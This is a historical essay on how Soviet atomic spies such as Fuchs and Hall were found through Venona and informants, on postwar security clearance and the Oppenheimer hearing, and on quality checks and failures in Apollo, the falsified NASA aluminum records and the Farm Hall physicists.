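Fuchs accurately reported ideas that the American physicists themselves believed, so a perfect investigation of his loyalty would have cleared him, and another spy at the conference would have confirmed his account. The error in those ideas came to light because capable people examined the physics.

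Bethe's prediction came true for the design but not for the whole Soviet program, which also included Tamm's group, who had never seen Fuchs's report. Secrecy is the most likely reason for withholding it from them. Withholding it left the program with a second team that had less reason to assume it should start from the American idea.

### The dispute over time saved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists and spies argued publicly over who deserved credit for the bomb. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001) complains of publications that credited the bomb to KGB spies rather than to scientists and engineers. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) presented previously unpublished material from Colonel Vladimir Barkovski of Russian intelligence without taking sides. Khariton and Smirnov replied that some members of the secret services may have exaggerated their own part.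 In *Soviet scientists speak out*, published at the same time, they pointed to what Soviet nuclear physicists had achieved before 1941.

The two camps disagreed more about credit than about how much time espionage saved. Khariton, one of the scientists' strongest defenders, readily told Higgins that it had brought the first Soviet test forward by two or three years. Holloway gives almost the same figure. He thinks the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, put the saving at about a year. They may prefer a figure that leaves more of the achievement to him. Khariton had the same kind of motive and still gave a higher figure, which makes his estimate more persuasive, although he never saw all the intelligence. In 1951 the staff of the Joint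 Committee on Atomic Energy, who had no access to Soviet records, estimated that espionage had saved at least eighteen months.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much effort espionage saved the Soviets, because they did not entirely trust the material and repeated all of the work independently. He also points out that most of the labor in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the details themselves.

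The shortage of uranium supports his caution. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough. A few months earlier, Khariton and Kikoin had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this find alone had saved them a year in building the experimental reactor. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble producing plutonium helped delay it until 1949. If a purely Soviet design would have been ready by 1949, getting the American one in 1945 saved work but did not make the test much earlier. The intelligence could still have saved time elsewhere, for example by helping Kurchatov choose among types of reactor.

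In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton described as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. The date fits Holloway's estimate but doesn't prove it. By then the designers had learned a great deal from building the copy of the American bomb, but they might have finished their own design sooner if they had not spent years on the copy. The evidence fits a saving of one to three years but can't narrow the range much further.

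### What the checking cost

Khariton claimed that his group repeated all the American calculations and that the spies saved it years. Both claims can be true, because research takes long partly because scientists spend much of their time on ideas that fail. Soviet designers could skip the simpler plutonium weapon that Los Alamos had abandoned in 1944 and spend their time confirming that implosion would succeed. Even if they redid every calculation, this took less time than finding a good design themselves.

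The hydrogen bomb reports had the opposite effect. Zeldovich's group spent time on an approach that would not work, and Tamm's group spent more time showing that. The program had to check both kinds of report, because nobody could know in advance which kind a report was.

Checking the reports took a small share of the whole project's effort. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. But only a few physicists could do the checking, and the program also needed them for its other work. The Moscow Times reported that Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior Russian intelligence official, told the news agency Itar-Tass that Soviet scientists could not have understood or assessed what the spies sent if they had not already been close to the answer.

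Trubnikov was defending his country's scientists, but Holloway reached the same conclusion from the history. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he thinks Soviet physicists used the intelligence well because their own research was advanced. He also notes that they developed hydrogen bombs independently. So the expertise that helped them use the intelligence could eventually have let them build an atomic bomb without it.

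Beria had almost unlimited power over the project but knew no physics. Kapitsa told Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation a story about Beria's visit to the plant that made plutonium metal. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed him a piece, and Beria asked how he could know it was really plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria said somebody could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it didn't cool down, and Beria walked off.

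Beria could check the result more easily, by asking a witness. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov had been an official observer at the American atomic tests in the Pacific in 1946. In August 1949 the authorities placed him a few kilometers from the first Soviet test. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up from the command bunker and asked him whether it had looked like the one he saw in 1946.

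## How the spies were found, and what changed afterward

The Manhattan Project's internal history, written years before the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, acknowledged espionage attempts but expressed the belief that "prompt action" in each case had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". The Department of Energy released the page containing this assessment in 2014, and it appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

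The Federation dates the history to 1944. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) reposts a New York Times report that dates what appears to be the same document to December 1945. If the later date is right, Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to Harry Gold six months earlier. The claim may still have been fair to the cases the Army knew about, but it couldn't cover the ones the Army had missed.

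### The spies caught during the war

The investigations at Berkeley and Chicago succeeded because the FBI was already watching the people the laboratory employees were talking to. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history published by two US intelligence agencies, describes the Berkeley case. The FBI had been watching Steve Nelson, a senior Communist Party official there, for weeks when Vassili Zarubin, a KGB general working as a Soviet consular official, visited him in April 1943. Agents listened to their conversation and from then on followed Zarubin until he left the country in 1944. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, reportedly knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until Nelson unwittingly revealed it that spring.

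Arthur Adams, a Soviet GRU officer, met a scientist in Chicago whom Klehr and Haynes identify as Clarence Hiskey. The FBI secretly searched Adams's New York apartment in 1944 and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Adams evaded surveillance and fled abroad.

The Army also had a Berkeley scientist dismissed in 1944 after he met Soviet consular officials. The National Counterintelligence Center treats him as a spy but doesn't name him. He was almost certainly Martin Kamen, a co-discoverer of carbon-14, who denied spying and later won a libel suit over the accusation.

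This method was much less likely to find spies at Los Alamos, where Fuchs and Hall met American couriers instead of Soviet officials. The Army did have one promising lead in Julius Rosenberg, whom it dismissed from a civilian job in the Signal Corps early in 1945 over his past Communist Party membership. His brother-in-law, Greenglass, was then working at Los Alamos.

American agencies also kept leads from one another. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter, typed on a Russian typewriter, that named Zarubin and ten other KGB officers. Agents judged it largely accurate, but according to Benson and Warner the FBI apparently didn't give other agencies copies until after the war.

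The National Counterintelligence Center writes that project agents learned of the Los Alamos espionage in "the late summer of 1945". That date is hard to reconcile with the identification of the spies there, which came in 1949 and 1950. The Center may have been thinking of Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk who defected in Ottawa that September and revealed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project. His evidence exposed Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, but did not identify the spies at Los Alamos.

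### How Venona worked

By the end of 1944, the United States had the evidence that would eventually expose Fuchs, but nobody could read it. Soviet officers in New York sent bulky documents to Moscow by courier and important messages by commercial telegraph, and the US Army had been collecting copies of the telegrams since 1939. In February 1943, codebreakers at Arlington Hall, an Army center in Virginia, began studying them. Colonel Carter Clarke ordered the work because he worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. The program, later code-named Venona, was not set up to find atomic spies.

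Soviet clerks encoded each message twice. They used a codebook to replace words and phrases with four-digit numbers, then added a string of random digits, called the key, digit by digit without carrying. The key came from a pad that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. If each page of key is used only once, an outsider can't break this system, even with the codebook. But for a few months in early 1942, a Soviet printing center printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into different pads.

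Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code for a word is 2371 and the key is 5846. The clerk sends 7117. Another clerk uses the same key to hide the code 4402, and sends 9248. Subtracting the second telegram from the first digit by digit, and adding ten wherever a result is negative, gives 8979. Subtracting 4402 from 2371 in the same way also gives 8979, so the subtraction has removed the key and only the codebook remains to be solved.

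Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, reconstructed the codebook by studying how the numbers were used. By late 1946 he had solved the part used to spell English names, and on 20 December he read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

The codebreakers never read these messages in real time, and they could read only some of them. NSA's *Venona Story*, by the US agency that inherited the program, reports that analysts could read 49 percent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942. Whether a spy was found therefore depended partly on which year his handlers mentioned him and which pad their clerk used.

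Analysts also had to interpret the names in the telegrams. The KGB gave cover names to people who had nothing to do with espionage, including President Roosevelt, and sometimes used one name for two people. In one translation, analysts identified "Bumblebee" as Greenglass, but they later corrected this to the journalist Walter Lippmann.

Soviet intelligence learned about the program from William Weisband, who worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who received translations as part of his job in Washington. Their warnings couldn't protect the telegrams that the Army had already copied.

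### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

In August or September 1949, American and British investigators concluded that the agent called "Rest" and later "Charles" was Fuchs. One telegram quoted a paper he had written. Philby seems to have learned of the identification by late September, but Fuchs had stopped meeting his contact earlier that year, so the KGB may have had no safe way to warn him.

The investigators had identified Fuchs as a spy but couldn't use their best evidence. According to *Venona* (Hatch, 2022), the Army gave the FBI the decrypted messages on condition that nobody would ever reveal them or use them in court, so the messages could only be "starter kits" for finding other evidence. British interrogators therefore needed a confession from Fuchs, and he confessed on 24 January 1950.

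Three days later he dictated a statement to William Skardon of MI5. In the extract published by The National Archives, Fuchs said there were intermediaries he had trusted with his life, and he didn't know if he could bring himself to give them away. The British arrested him on 2 February. He pleaded guilty at his trial on 1 March, which took an hour and a half. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, of which he served nine.

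Fuchs knew his American courier only as "Raymond". According to the CIA's *The Brother*, a review of a book about Greenglass, the FBI worked out that Raymond was Gold, whom it had already questioned in 1947 in another espionage investigation. Gold confessed on 22 May 1950. The FBI's *The Atom Spy Case* says his admissions led to Greenglass, whom he had visited on a trip when he also saw Fuchs. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, had also suspected since February that one cover name in the telegrams belonged to an enlisted man at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and named Rosenberg.

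Rosenberg admitted nothing, and the chain of confessions largely stopped with him. Gardner's employer, the Armed Forces Security Agency, noted in a summary of 22 August 1950 that Rosenberg's refusal to talk left no satisfactory basis for arresting or even questioning another suspect (AFSA, 1950). A court convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1951, along with Morton Sobell, an engineer who had stolen secrets unrelated to the bomb. The government executed the Rosenbergs in June 1953. Sobell maintained his innocence until 2008, when he admitted spying.

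The case against Ethel Rosenberg shows the danger of relying on people who confess. Her brother, Greenglass, testified that she had typed his notes, and in return his wife, Ruth, escaped prosecution. But in 1950 he had told a grand jury that he had never spoken to Ethel about the matter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) quotes him as later saying that Ruth had probably done the typing, though he didn't remember.

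Gardner's summary states that Ethel Rosenberg knew about her husband's work but, because of ill health, "did not engage in the work herself". Her sons take this as proof that she was not a spy. ABC News' *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War* notes that some historians see evidence that she supported his activities. Gardner's statement rests on one 1944 telegram, so it can't establish everything she did, but it is hard to reconcile with treating her as an equal partner.

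### Why Hall went free

The telegrams were more explicit about Hall than about Fuchs. One from November 1944 spelled out Hall's name and described a report on Los Alamos that he had handed over. It also named his friend Saville Sax. According to Gardner's summary, the two "cannot be arrested yet" because the decrypted messages were the only sign of their activities. When FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, he didn't confess, and prosecutors never charged him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking.

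The FBI had got around this problem with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst it identified from the telegrams in 1948. She still had access to secrets, so agents routed bait through her office and arrested her when she met a Soviet official. Even then, appeal courts overturned both her convictions. Hall had left Los Alamos and was at the University of Chicago, so the FBI had little chance of catching him passing secrets.

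His brother Edward was an Air Force officer. The Nation found that Hoover wrote to the Air Force about Edward in 1951, which raises the possibility that the service wanted to avoid a scandal. But Gardner had described the lack of usable evidence months before those letters, and that problem is enough to explain the decision.

### How an informant exposed Seborer

Venona never produced a readable message about Oscar Seborer, but postwar security reviews flagged him on other grounds. In August 1949 the head of the Navy laboratory where he worked recommended removing him as a security risk. Within weeks a review board reversed this and asked for more investigation. The laboratory decided in April 1950 that it could keep him, but he moved to a Navy office in Washington, where a former colleague reported him again. When he resigned in June 1951, he was the only man in his unit without a clearance.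 He sailed for Europe a month later.

These reviews had found that Seborer's family had Communist ties but, according to Klehr and Haynes, no hint of espionage. The FBI learned of his espionage only because one of its informants, Jack Childs, was an old friend of Seborer's contact, the lawyer Isidore Needleman. Childs was a Communist Party official whom the FBI had recruited in 1952. In late 1954 he heard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Over the next year Needleman asked Childs to help him trace Seborer and his brother Stuart, and gradually told Childs what Seborer had done. A microphone in Needleman's office confirmed part of the story.

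The FBI then had the same difficulty as with the telegrams. If its agents questioned too many people about Seborer, Needleman might realize who had talked, so the agents pretended to be following up a letter from a worried relative of the family. By then Seborer had been out of reach for about four years.

### Whether later cases followed the pattern

All four Los Alamos spies were discovered through Soviet messages or through someone on the Soviet side who talked, not by colleagues or wartime checks. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both sold secrets to Moscow decades later, when their agencies had much more experience and were looking for spies, so their cases are a useful test of whether an agency can catch its own spies.

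*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, a Lawfare article (Graves 2026), briefly describes the case of Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence. His case closely fits the earlier pattern. Routine monitoring didn't catch him. The FBI identified him from evidence, some of it physical, that it obtained from a Russian source, after spending years suspecting an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley.

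Ames fits it less well. He passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his salary, and the CIA missed or explained away several warning signs. But investigators eventually examined his finances and combined what they found with reports from sources. Financial checks would have done little to expose Fuchs or Hall, who weren't spying for money.

| Spy | Began spying | Identified or arrested | Main evidence |
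|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | Soviet telegrams, then his confession |
| Hall | 1944 | 1949–50 | Soviet telegrams |
| Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 | Gold's confession and Soviet telegrams |
| Seborer | by 1945 | 1955 | Informant |
| Hanssen | 1979 | 2001 | Russian source |
| Ames | 1985 | 1994 | Finances and intelligence sources |

The delays range from about five years to more than twenty. They exclude any spy who was never found, so the true average may be longer. Early screening may also have worked better than the table suggests, since anyone it turned away would never have had secrets to pass on.

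### Clearance after the war

Congress wrote clearance into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947. It could not give people access to restricted data, the legal term for most secret information about atomic weapons and materials, until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Commission then had to decide that their access would not endanger national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this test but left most of the investigating to the Civil Service Commission.

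The 1946 act also cut off nearly all atomic cooperation with Britain, so Americans would rarely have to rely on a British guarantee again. Some gaps remained. Ten months after the Commission took over, Fuchs attended the declassification conference in Washington as a British delegate.

In March 1947 President Truman extended loyalty checks to the whole federal government. Each agency had to set up a loyalty board, and membership in a group the Attorney General considered subversive could count as disloyalty. This rule would have given investigators a reason to question Greenglass, who had belonged to the Young Communist League.

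Communist Party membership was a poor way to tell spies from other Communists. Benson and Warner cite an estimate of 50,000 to 75,000 party members before the war. The NSA counts several hundred people in the United States whom Soviet intelligence claimed as agents or contacts in the surviving telegrams. Even if all of them had been party members, they would have been only about one member in a hundred. The telegrams are incomplete, but the real number would have to be many times higher for membership to be good evidence of spying.

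A single check also goes out of date. The government later began reinvestigating people with high-level clearances, typically every five years, and has been replacing these periodic reviews with continuous automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. Graves explains that checks are repeated because people change, adversaries adapt, and risks nobody could see at hiring may become visible later.

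Clearance depends heavily on other people. An initial investigation relies on people who know the applicant to notice anything important and report it honestly. Peierls knew Fuchs well and vouched for him in good faith. Repeated vetting relies on a change in loyalty showing up in a person's records or behavior, and on colleagues reporting what they see. This had some chance of catching Ames, who suddenly had money. It would have had much less chance of catching Fuchs, who was already a spy when he reached America, so his colleagues there had no earlier behavior to compare.

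### The two-person rule

For nuclear weapons themselves, the US military adopted a rule that doesn't depend on deciding who is loyal. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or certain critical components, and each must know enough about the task to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other.

The rule depends on a second person who is competent, pays attention, will object, and isn't working with the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cleared worker in 500 is disloyal. If supervisors pair workers at random, both members will be disloyal in about one pair in 250,000. But disloyal people are sometimes connected. Greenglass became a spy through his wife and brother-in-law, and Seborer belonged to a group with two of his brothers. The military therefore also screens the people it allows to form these pairs.

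The two-person rule is much better at protecting the integrity of a task than the confidentiality of what people learn from it, because a companion can stop somebody from turning the wrong switch but not from remembering what they saw. Fuchs wrote reports with Bethe, who was loyal and understood the physics at least as well as he did, but Fuchs still described the same work to Gold. The rule also works best when each step can be checked against a written procedure, which a physicist trying out a new idea doesn't have.

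### The Oppenheimer hearing

The stricter rules also removed people who had not spied. The Fuchs case led British authorities to question the loyalty of several other atomic scientists and watch them for long periods, which damaged some of their careers. The best-known American case was Oppenheimer's. Groves had overruled his security officers to clear him in 1943, and after the war Oppenheimer became the Atomic Energy Commission's most prominent scientific adviser.

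In November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered that Oppenheimer have no further access to secrets while the matter was investigated. Kenneth Nichols, the engineer who had overseen Oak Ridge and Hanford and was now the Commission's general manager, set out the formal charges in a letter. Most of them concerned associations that Groves had known about in 1943, but they also included Oppenheimer's opposition in 1949 to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb.

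A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to Pash in 1943 about the approach from his friend Haakon Chevalier. Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. Groves defended his wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer, but said he would not clear him now under the Atomic Energy Act as he interpreted it. By 1954 the bomb had been built, and the law emphasized the security risk, which Groves had been free in 1943 to weigh against the project's need for a director.

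The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Commission agreed by four votes to one, citing his associations and defects of character. It did not find that he had ever passed on a secret.

Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to end the next day, so the government lost little already arranged work by revoking his security clearance. The effect on other scientists was probably more serious. Nearly 500 at Los Alamos signed a protest, and anyone advising the government could see that unwelcome technical advice might later count against them.

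The procedure had been unfair. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the Commission, while much of the evidence against him was withheld from the lawyers. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the 1954 decision because the Commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

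## The Apollo program's contractors, and later cases of deliberately bad work

The case against Oppenheimer did not rest on faults in his technical work. NASA's Apollo program, which put the first people on the Moon in July 1969, had fewer secrets to protect than the Manhattan Project but depended just as much on sound work. Its engineers had to combine parts from many companies into one spacecraft, and they had ruled out in-flight repairs as impractical.

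### How NASA combined the parts

NASA called this work integration. According to *Apollo Integration*, an extract from a NASA history, the program brought in scores of contractors, labor unions and government organizations that earlier rocket programs hadn't had to deal with. They quarreled, and NASA's own centers struggled for power, but the shared aim of reaching the Moon helped keep them working together. NASA headquarters couldn't handle all the integration itself, so it hired General Electric to help.

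George Low, who managed the development of the spacecraft, wrote in NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1970) that one of his rules was to keep the connections between complicated pieces of hardware as few as possible, so that two organizations could work fairly independently. Only about 100 wires linked the spacecraft to its Saturn rocket, so one person could understand all of them and work out how a change on either side would affect the other. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, times as many people.

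NASA also required each contractor to write a plan for controlling the quality of its own work, and published a guide to what the plan should contain, *Preparation of a Contractor's Quality Program Plan* (1966). According to NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970), the program had rules from May 1964 for configuration management, which means keeping an exact record of the current design and controlling every change to it. *The Command and Service Module Milestone Review Process*, by the NASA engineers Brendle and York, describes a series of formal reviews of each spacecraft from manufacturing to launch.

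Low distrusted changes, because even a simple one made earlier tests and flights less reliable as evidence. A board he chaired met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969. It considered 1,697 changes and rejected 356, after earlier reviews had removed the less important proposals. It examined a small piece of plastic for the astronauts' ballpoint pens in as much technical detail as a new hatch.

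Engineers tested a few examples of each design under harsh conditions to check the design, then tested every item meant for flight to check the workmanship. They tested components before delivery and again before installation, then groups of systems, and finally the complete spacecraft.

*Certification Test Program*, by Levine and McCarty, reports that NASA gave up on proving statistically how reliable the Apollo hardware was because doing so was impractical and too expensive. To be 95 percent confident that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use. NASA instead tested a limited amount of hardware and investigated every anomaly.

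These investigations continued after each flight. On Apollo 10, for example, the temperature in one of the fuel cells that supplied electricity began to swing up and down. The swings did no harm, but the engineers couldn't be sure they would stay small next time. Within weeks, the engineers had analyzed the system, run a complete fuel cell on the ground, and worked out how to stop the swings.

Even a successful test of a complete system could miss serious faults. The Manhattan Project had relied on a single such test, Trinity. NASA repeated the first flight of the Saturn V rocket, Apollo 4, even though it had been almost perfect. The second flight, Apollo 6, had major failures caused by defects that had not been apparent on the first.

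### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. The mission was later named Apollo 1, but the inquiry used its earlier number, 204. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc as the most probable cause, though the board couldn't conclusively identify what started the fire.

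The board found no evidence of sabotage. It found poorly made wiring, chronic leaks of a flammable coolant, and far too much combustible material in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. These faults were enough to explain the fire, much as rust had been enough to explain the failed magnets at Oak Ridge. The main remedies, removing combustible material and making the cabin easier to escape, would protect a crew regardless of what had caused the first spark.

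The records were in poor shape too. When the contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were outstanding. Engineers issued 623 more after delivery, and 22 of the most recent had not reached the configuration records by the time of the fire. NASA and the contractor had agreed orally to start the test before anyone completed and signed the list of conditions for it. People had fallen behind with the paperwork, and the board didn't accuse anybody of falsifying it.

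Samuel Phillips, the program's director, had led a review of the contractor, North American, because its work was late and over budget, and his findings were highly critical. NASA says in its introduction to his notes that its administrator, James Webb, apparently didn't know about the review until after the fire.

Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American, also warned his superiors, and then reporters, about poor workmanship, contamination and broken safety rules. According to NASA, the company dismissed him on 5 January 1967, about three weeks before the fire. It then reviewed his charges and conceded only that some were partly valid.

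*Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, treats Baron skeptically, noting that he relied on hearsay and had filed so many complaints that his department ran out of forms. One engineer joked that if NASA had heeded them all, nobody would have reached the Moon until 2069. Baron was right that something was badly wrong, but with so many reports, his managers could not easily have told which fault was likely to kill someone. NASA, which published the history, also had some reason to be hard on Baron because he had embarrassed the agency.

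After the fire, NASA sent 79 questions to the suppliers of 33 spacecraft assemblies, asking how they tested their products. Simpkinson writes in *Testing to Ensure Mission Success* that many of the tests were inadequate and some didn't exist. Suppliers had often shaken components so gently that bad workmanship didn't show. NASA made the tests harsher, and by December 1969 engineers had run more than 15,000 of them.

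Failures caused by faulty designs and badly run tests gradually fell to about 1.5 percent each. Workmanship errors stayed at roughly 5 percent, presumably because workers could make a new mistake on each new item. Simpkinson calculated that the tests were removing about 65 potentially serious failures from each flight. When he published this in March 1970, he could still report that no hardware failure on the first six crewed Apollo flights had affected safety or mission success.

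### The Apollo 13 oxygen tank

Apollo 13 took off the following month. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, one of its oxygen tanks failed and the crew had to abandon the Moon landing. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* traces the failure back through eight years of documents.

The tank contained a heater with two switches that were supposed to cut the power if it got too hot. In 1962 North American told the tank's maker, Beech Aircraft, that the heater would run on 28 volts, the spacecraft's own supply. In 1965 North American changed the specification to 65 volts, because the launch site used a higher-voltage supply to pressurize the tank faster. Beech did not update the specification for the switches it ordered. NASA, North American and Beech all reviewed the documents and missed the discrepancy.

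The tests did not reveal it either, because no one had required the switches to open at the higher voltage. The heaters had run at 65 volts many times without trouble, but only in fairly full tanks, which kept the switches cold and closed.

In March 1970 launch workers couldn't empty the tank in the usual way. The board thought a pipe inside it had probably come loose, possibly when the shelf holding the tank dropped about five centimeters at the contractor's plant. *Moonport* adds that company officials had investigated the drop and decided it had done no damage. The workers instead boiled the oxygen off by running the heater for about eight hours. As the switches began to open, the current welded them shut.

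Parts of the heater may then have reached 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough to ruin the insulation on nearby wires. Nobody noticed, though instruments at the launch site could have revealed this. The temperature reading went off the scale, and the heater current never cut out. In flight, a short circuit set fire to the remaining insulation.

The board blamed an "unusual combination of mistakes" and a design that left little room for them. The case is a fair example of how well Apollo's engineers could diagnose a failure. They hadn't foreseen this one, but within about seven weeks they could explain it and recommend a different tank.

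### What the checks took on trust

Many of Apollo's tests would have worked even if a supplier was dishonest, because an engineer who shakes a component and monitors its circuits can see it fail, whatever its maker has promised. But somebody must still report the failure. Simpkinson warned that big failures always got attention and that "the minor unreported failure is the one that slips by". He seems to have been thinking of people who saw something odd and thought it too trivial to mention, but anyone hiding a fault on purpose would also leave it out of the reports.

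Apollo's investigators relied on records even more than its testers did. The Apollo 13 board found the mismatched switches because the old specifications, purchase details and electrical readings survived and were accurate. If Beech had rewritten its papers to hide the mistake, the board would have needed more time and might have settled on the wrong cause.

For some properties, the buyer has little to rely on besides the record. A laboratory measures a metal's strength by stretching a sample until it breaks, so it can't test the piece that will fly. The buyer either pays to test more samples or accepts the supplier's certificate.

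### The falsified aluminum records

NASA had accepted such certificates for the Taurus XL rockets that carried two of its climate satellites. In 2009 the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite on its way through the atmosphere, did not come off the rocket carrying the Orbiting Carbon Observatory. The extra weight kept the rocket too slow to reach orbit. In March 2011 NASA lost a second satellite, Glory, in the same way.

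The first inquiry couldn't find the underlying cause. *NASA Releases Orbiting Carbon Observatory Accident Summary*, from the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists four possible causes, including a fault in the frangible joints, which are metal joints that a small explosive charge breaks open to release the fairing. The rocket's builder, Orbital Sciences, made changes to address the suspected causes before Glory flew. For example, it replaced the gas system that pushed the fairing halves apart and added a sensor to confirm that the new system worked.

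That sensor helped the second inquiry board rule out the gas system and concentrate on one joint that had not broken completely, according to NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release*. But the board had no wreckage to examine and couldn't determine a root cause either. It suspected that a rubber part inside the joint had slumped during launch, and warned that loose manufacturing controls might let material properties vary. That warning was close to what NASA later concluded, but the board was still looking for an unintentional fault.

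NASA's launch engineers kept investigating. Popular Science's *Fraudulent aluminum cost NASA two missions and $700 million* reports that in 2012 they tested "remnants" from the two missions and got results that didn't match the supplier's certificates. The remnants were presumably left over from manufacturing, since the rockets were gone. The supplier, Sapa Profiles in Oregon, had made the aluminum for the joints. NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department took up the case.

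The fraud had lasted 19 years. The Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes what the company admitted in 2019. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager had employees change failing test results to passing ones by hand. From about 2002, Dennis Balius, the testing laboratory's supervisor, had employees do the same in the company's computers. The fraud continued until September 2015, three years after NASA's tests had raised doubts about the certificates.

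Balius got three years in prison. The company and its parent agreed to pay about $47 million in total to settle. NASA put its losses from the two launches at more than $700 million. By comparison, the Department of Justice's *Former Supervisor at Portland, Oregon-Area Manufacturing Company Pleads Guilty* gives the company's sales from more than 4,000 results altered under Balius as just over $6.8 million.

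The company admitted the forgeries and that its aluminum had gone into joints for NASA's rockets. It disputes that the metal caused the failures, and no court has decided the question. NASA's case is fairly strong, because the Glory board had traced the fault to one of these joints before anyone publicly accused the supplier. But the rubber part might also have contributed, and a more thoroughly tested joint might have worked even with weaker metal.

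Nobody involved seems to have wanted a rocket to fail. The employees wanted to avoid scrapping metal, ship orders on time and collect their bonuses. The poor aluminum was an ordinary manufacturing problem, and testing would have exposed it if employees had not deliberately falsified the certificates. As with the nails in the cables at Oak Ridge, checks on political loyalty would not have helped.

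NASA's launch director, Jim Norman, said that the agency "is not able to retest every single component", but it doesn't need to. A few surprise tests by an independent laboratory might have exposed thousands of forgeries much sooner, since the same people repeated them for years. Such tests would have been much less likely to catch a single forged certificate. The company has since automated its own tests, which should make casual alterations harder, although Balius's group had already shown that people can falsify computer records too.

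### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Investigators in the aluminum case could compare the metal with its certificate, but it is much harder to tell whether a scientist has done less than he could. Historians have argued since 1945 about whether Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium research, and his colleagues held back. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and some of the physicists later suggested that they hadn't really wanted to build one.

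In July 1945 the British detained ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists don't seem to have suspected it. When one wondered aloud whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British weren't that cunning. On 6 August they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and at first Heisenberg didn't believe it.

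That evening Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, replied that he didn't believe that. Heisenberg said he had been glad at heart that they were working on a reactor and not a bomb. He also far overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. About a week later, in a lecture to his colleagues, he got the physics roughly right.

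The argument continued after the British government released the transcripts in 1992. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), the journalist Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg had understood the bomb much better than he let on and had quietly steered the project away from it. In Powers's view, Heisenberg recovered so quickly in August because he had known the answer all along. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited and annotated the transcripts, thought Heisenberg had worked the problem out properly only after learning that it had a solution.

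The historian Mark Walker instead emphasizes that the German army decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and so never paid for an industrial effort. The physicists therefore had little opportunity to build a bomb or to refuse to build one.

The events of 1942 fit more than one of these accounts. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg and his colleagues what they needed, and he recalled being annoyed by how little they wanted. A physicist might have asked for very little because he hoped the project would fail, because he sincerely thought a bomb was years away, or because he was afraid of promising Hitler's government a weapon he couldn't deliver.

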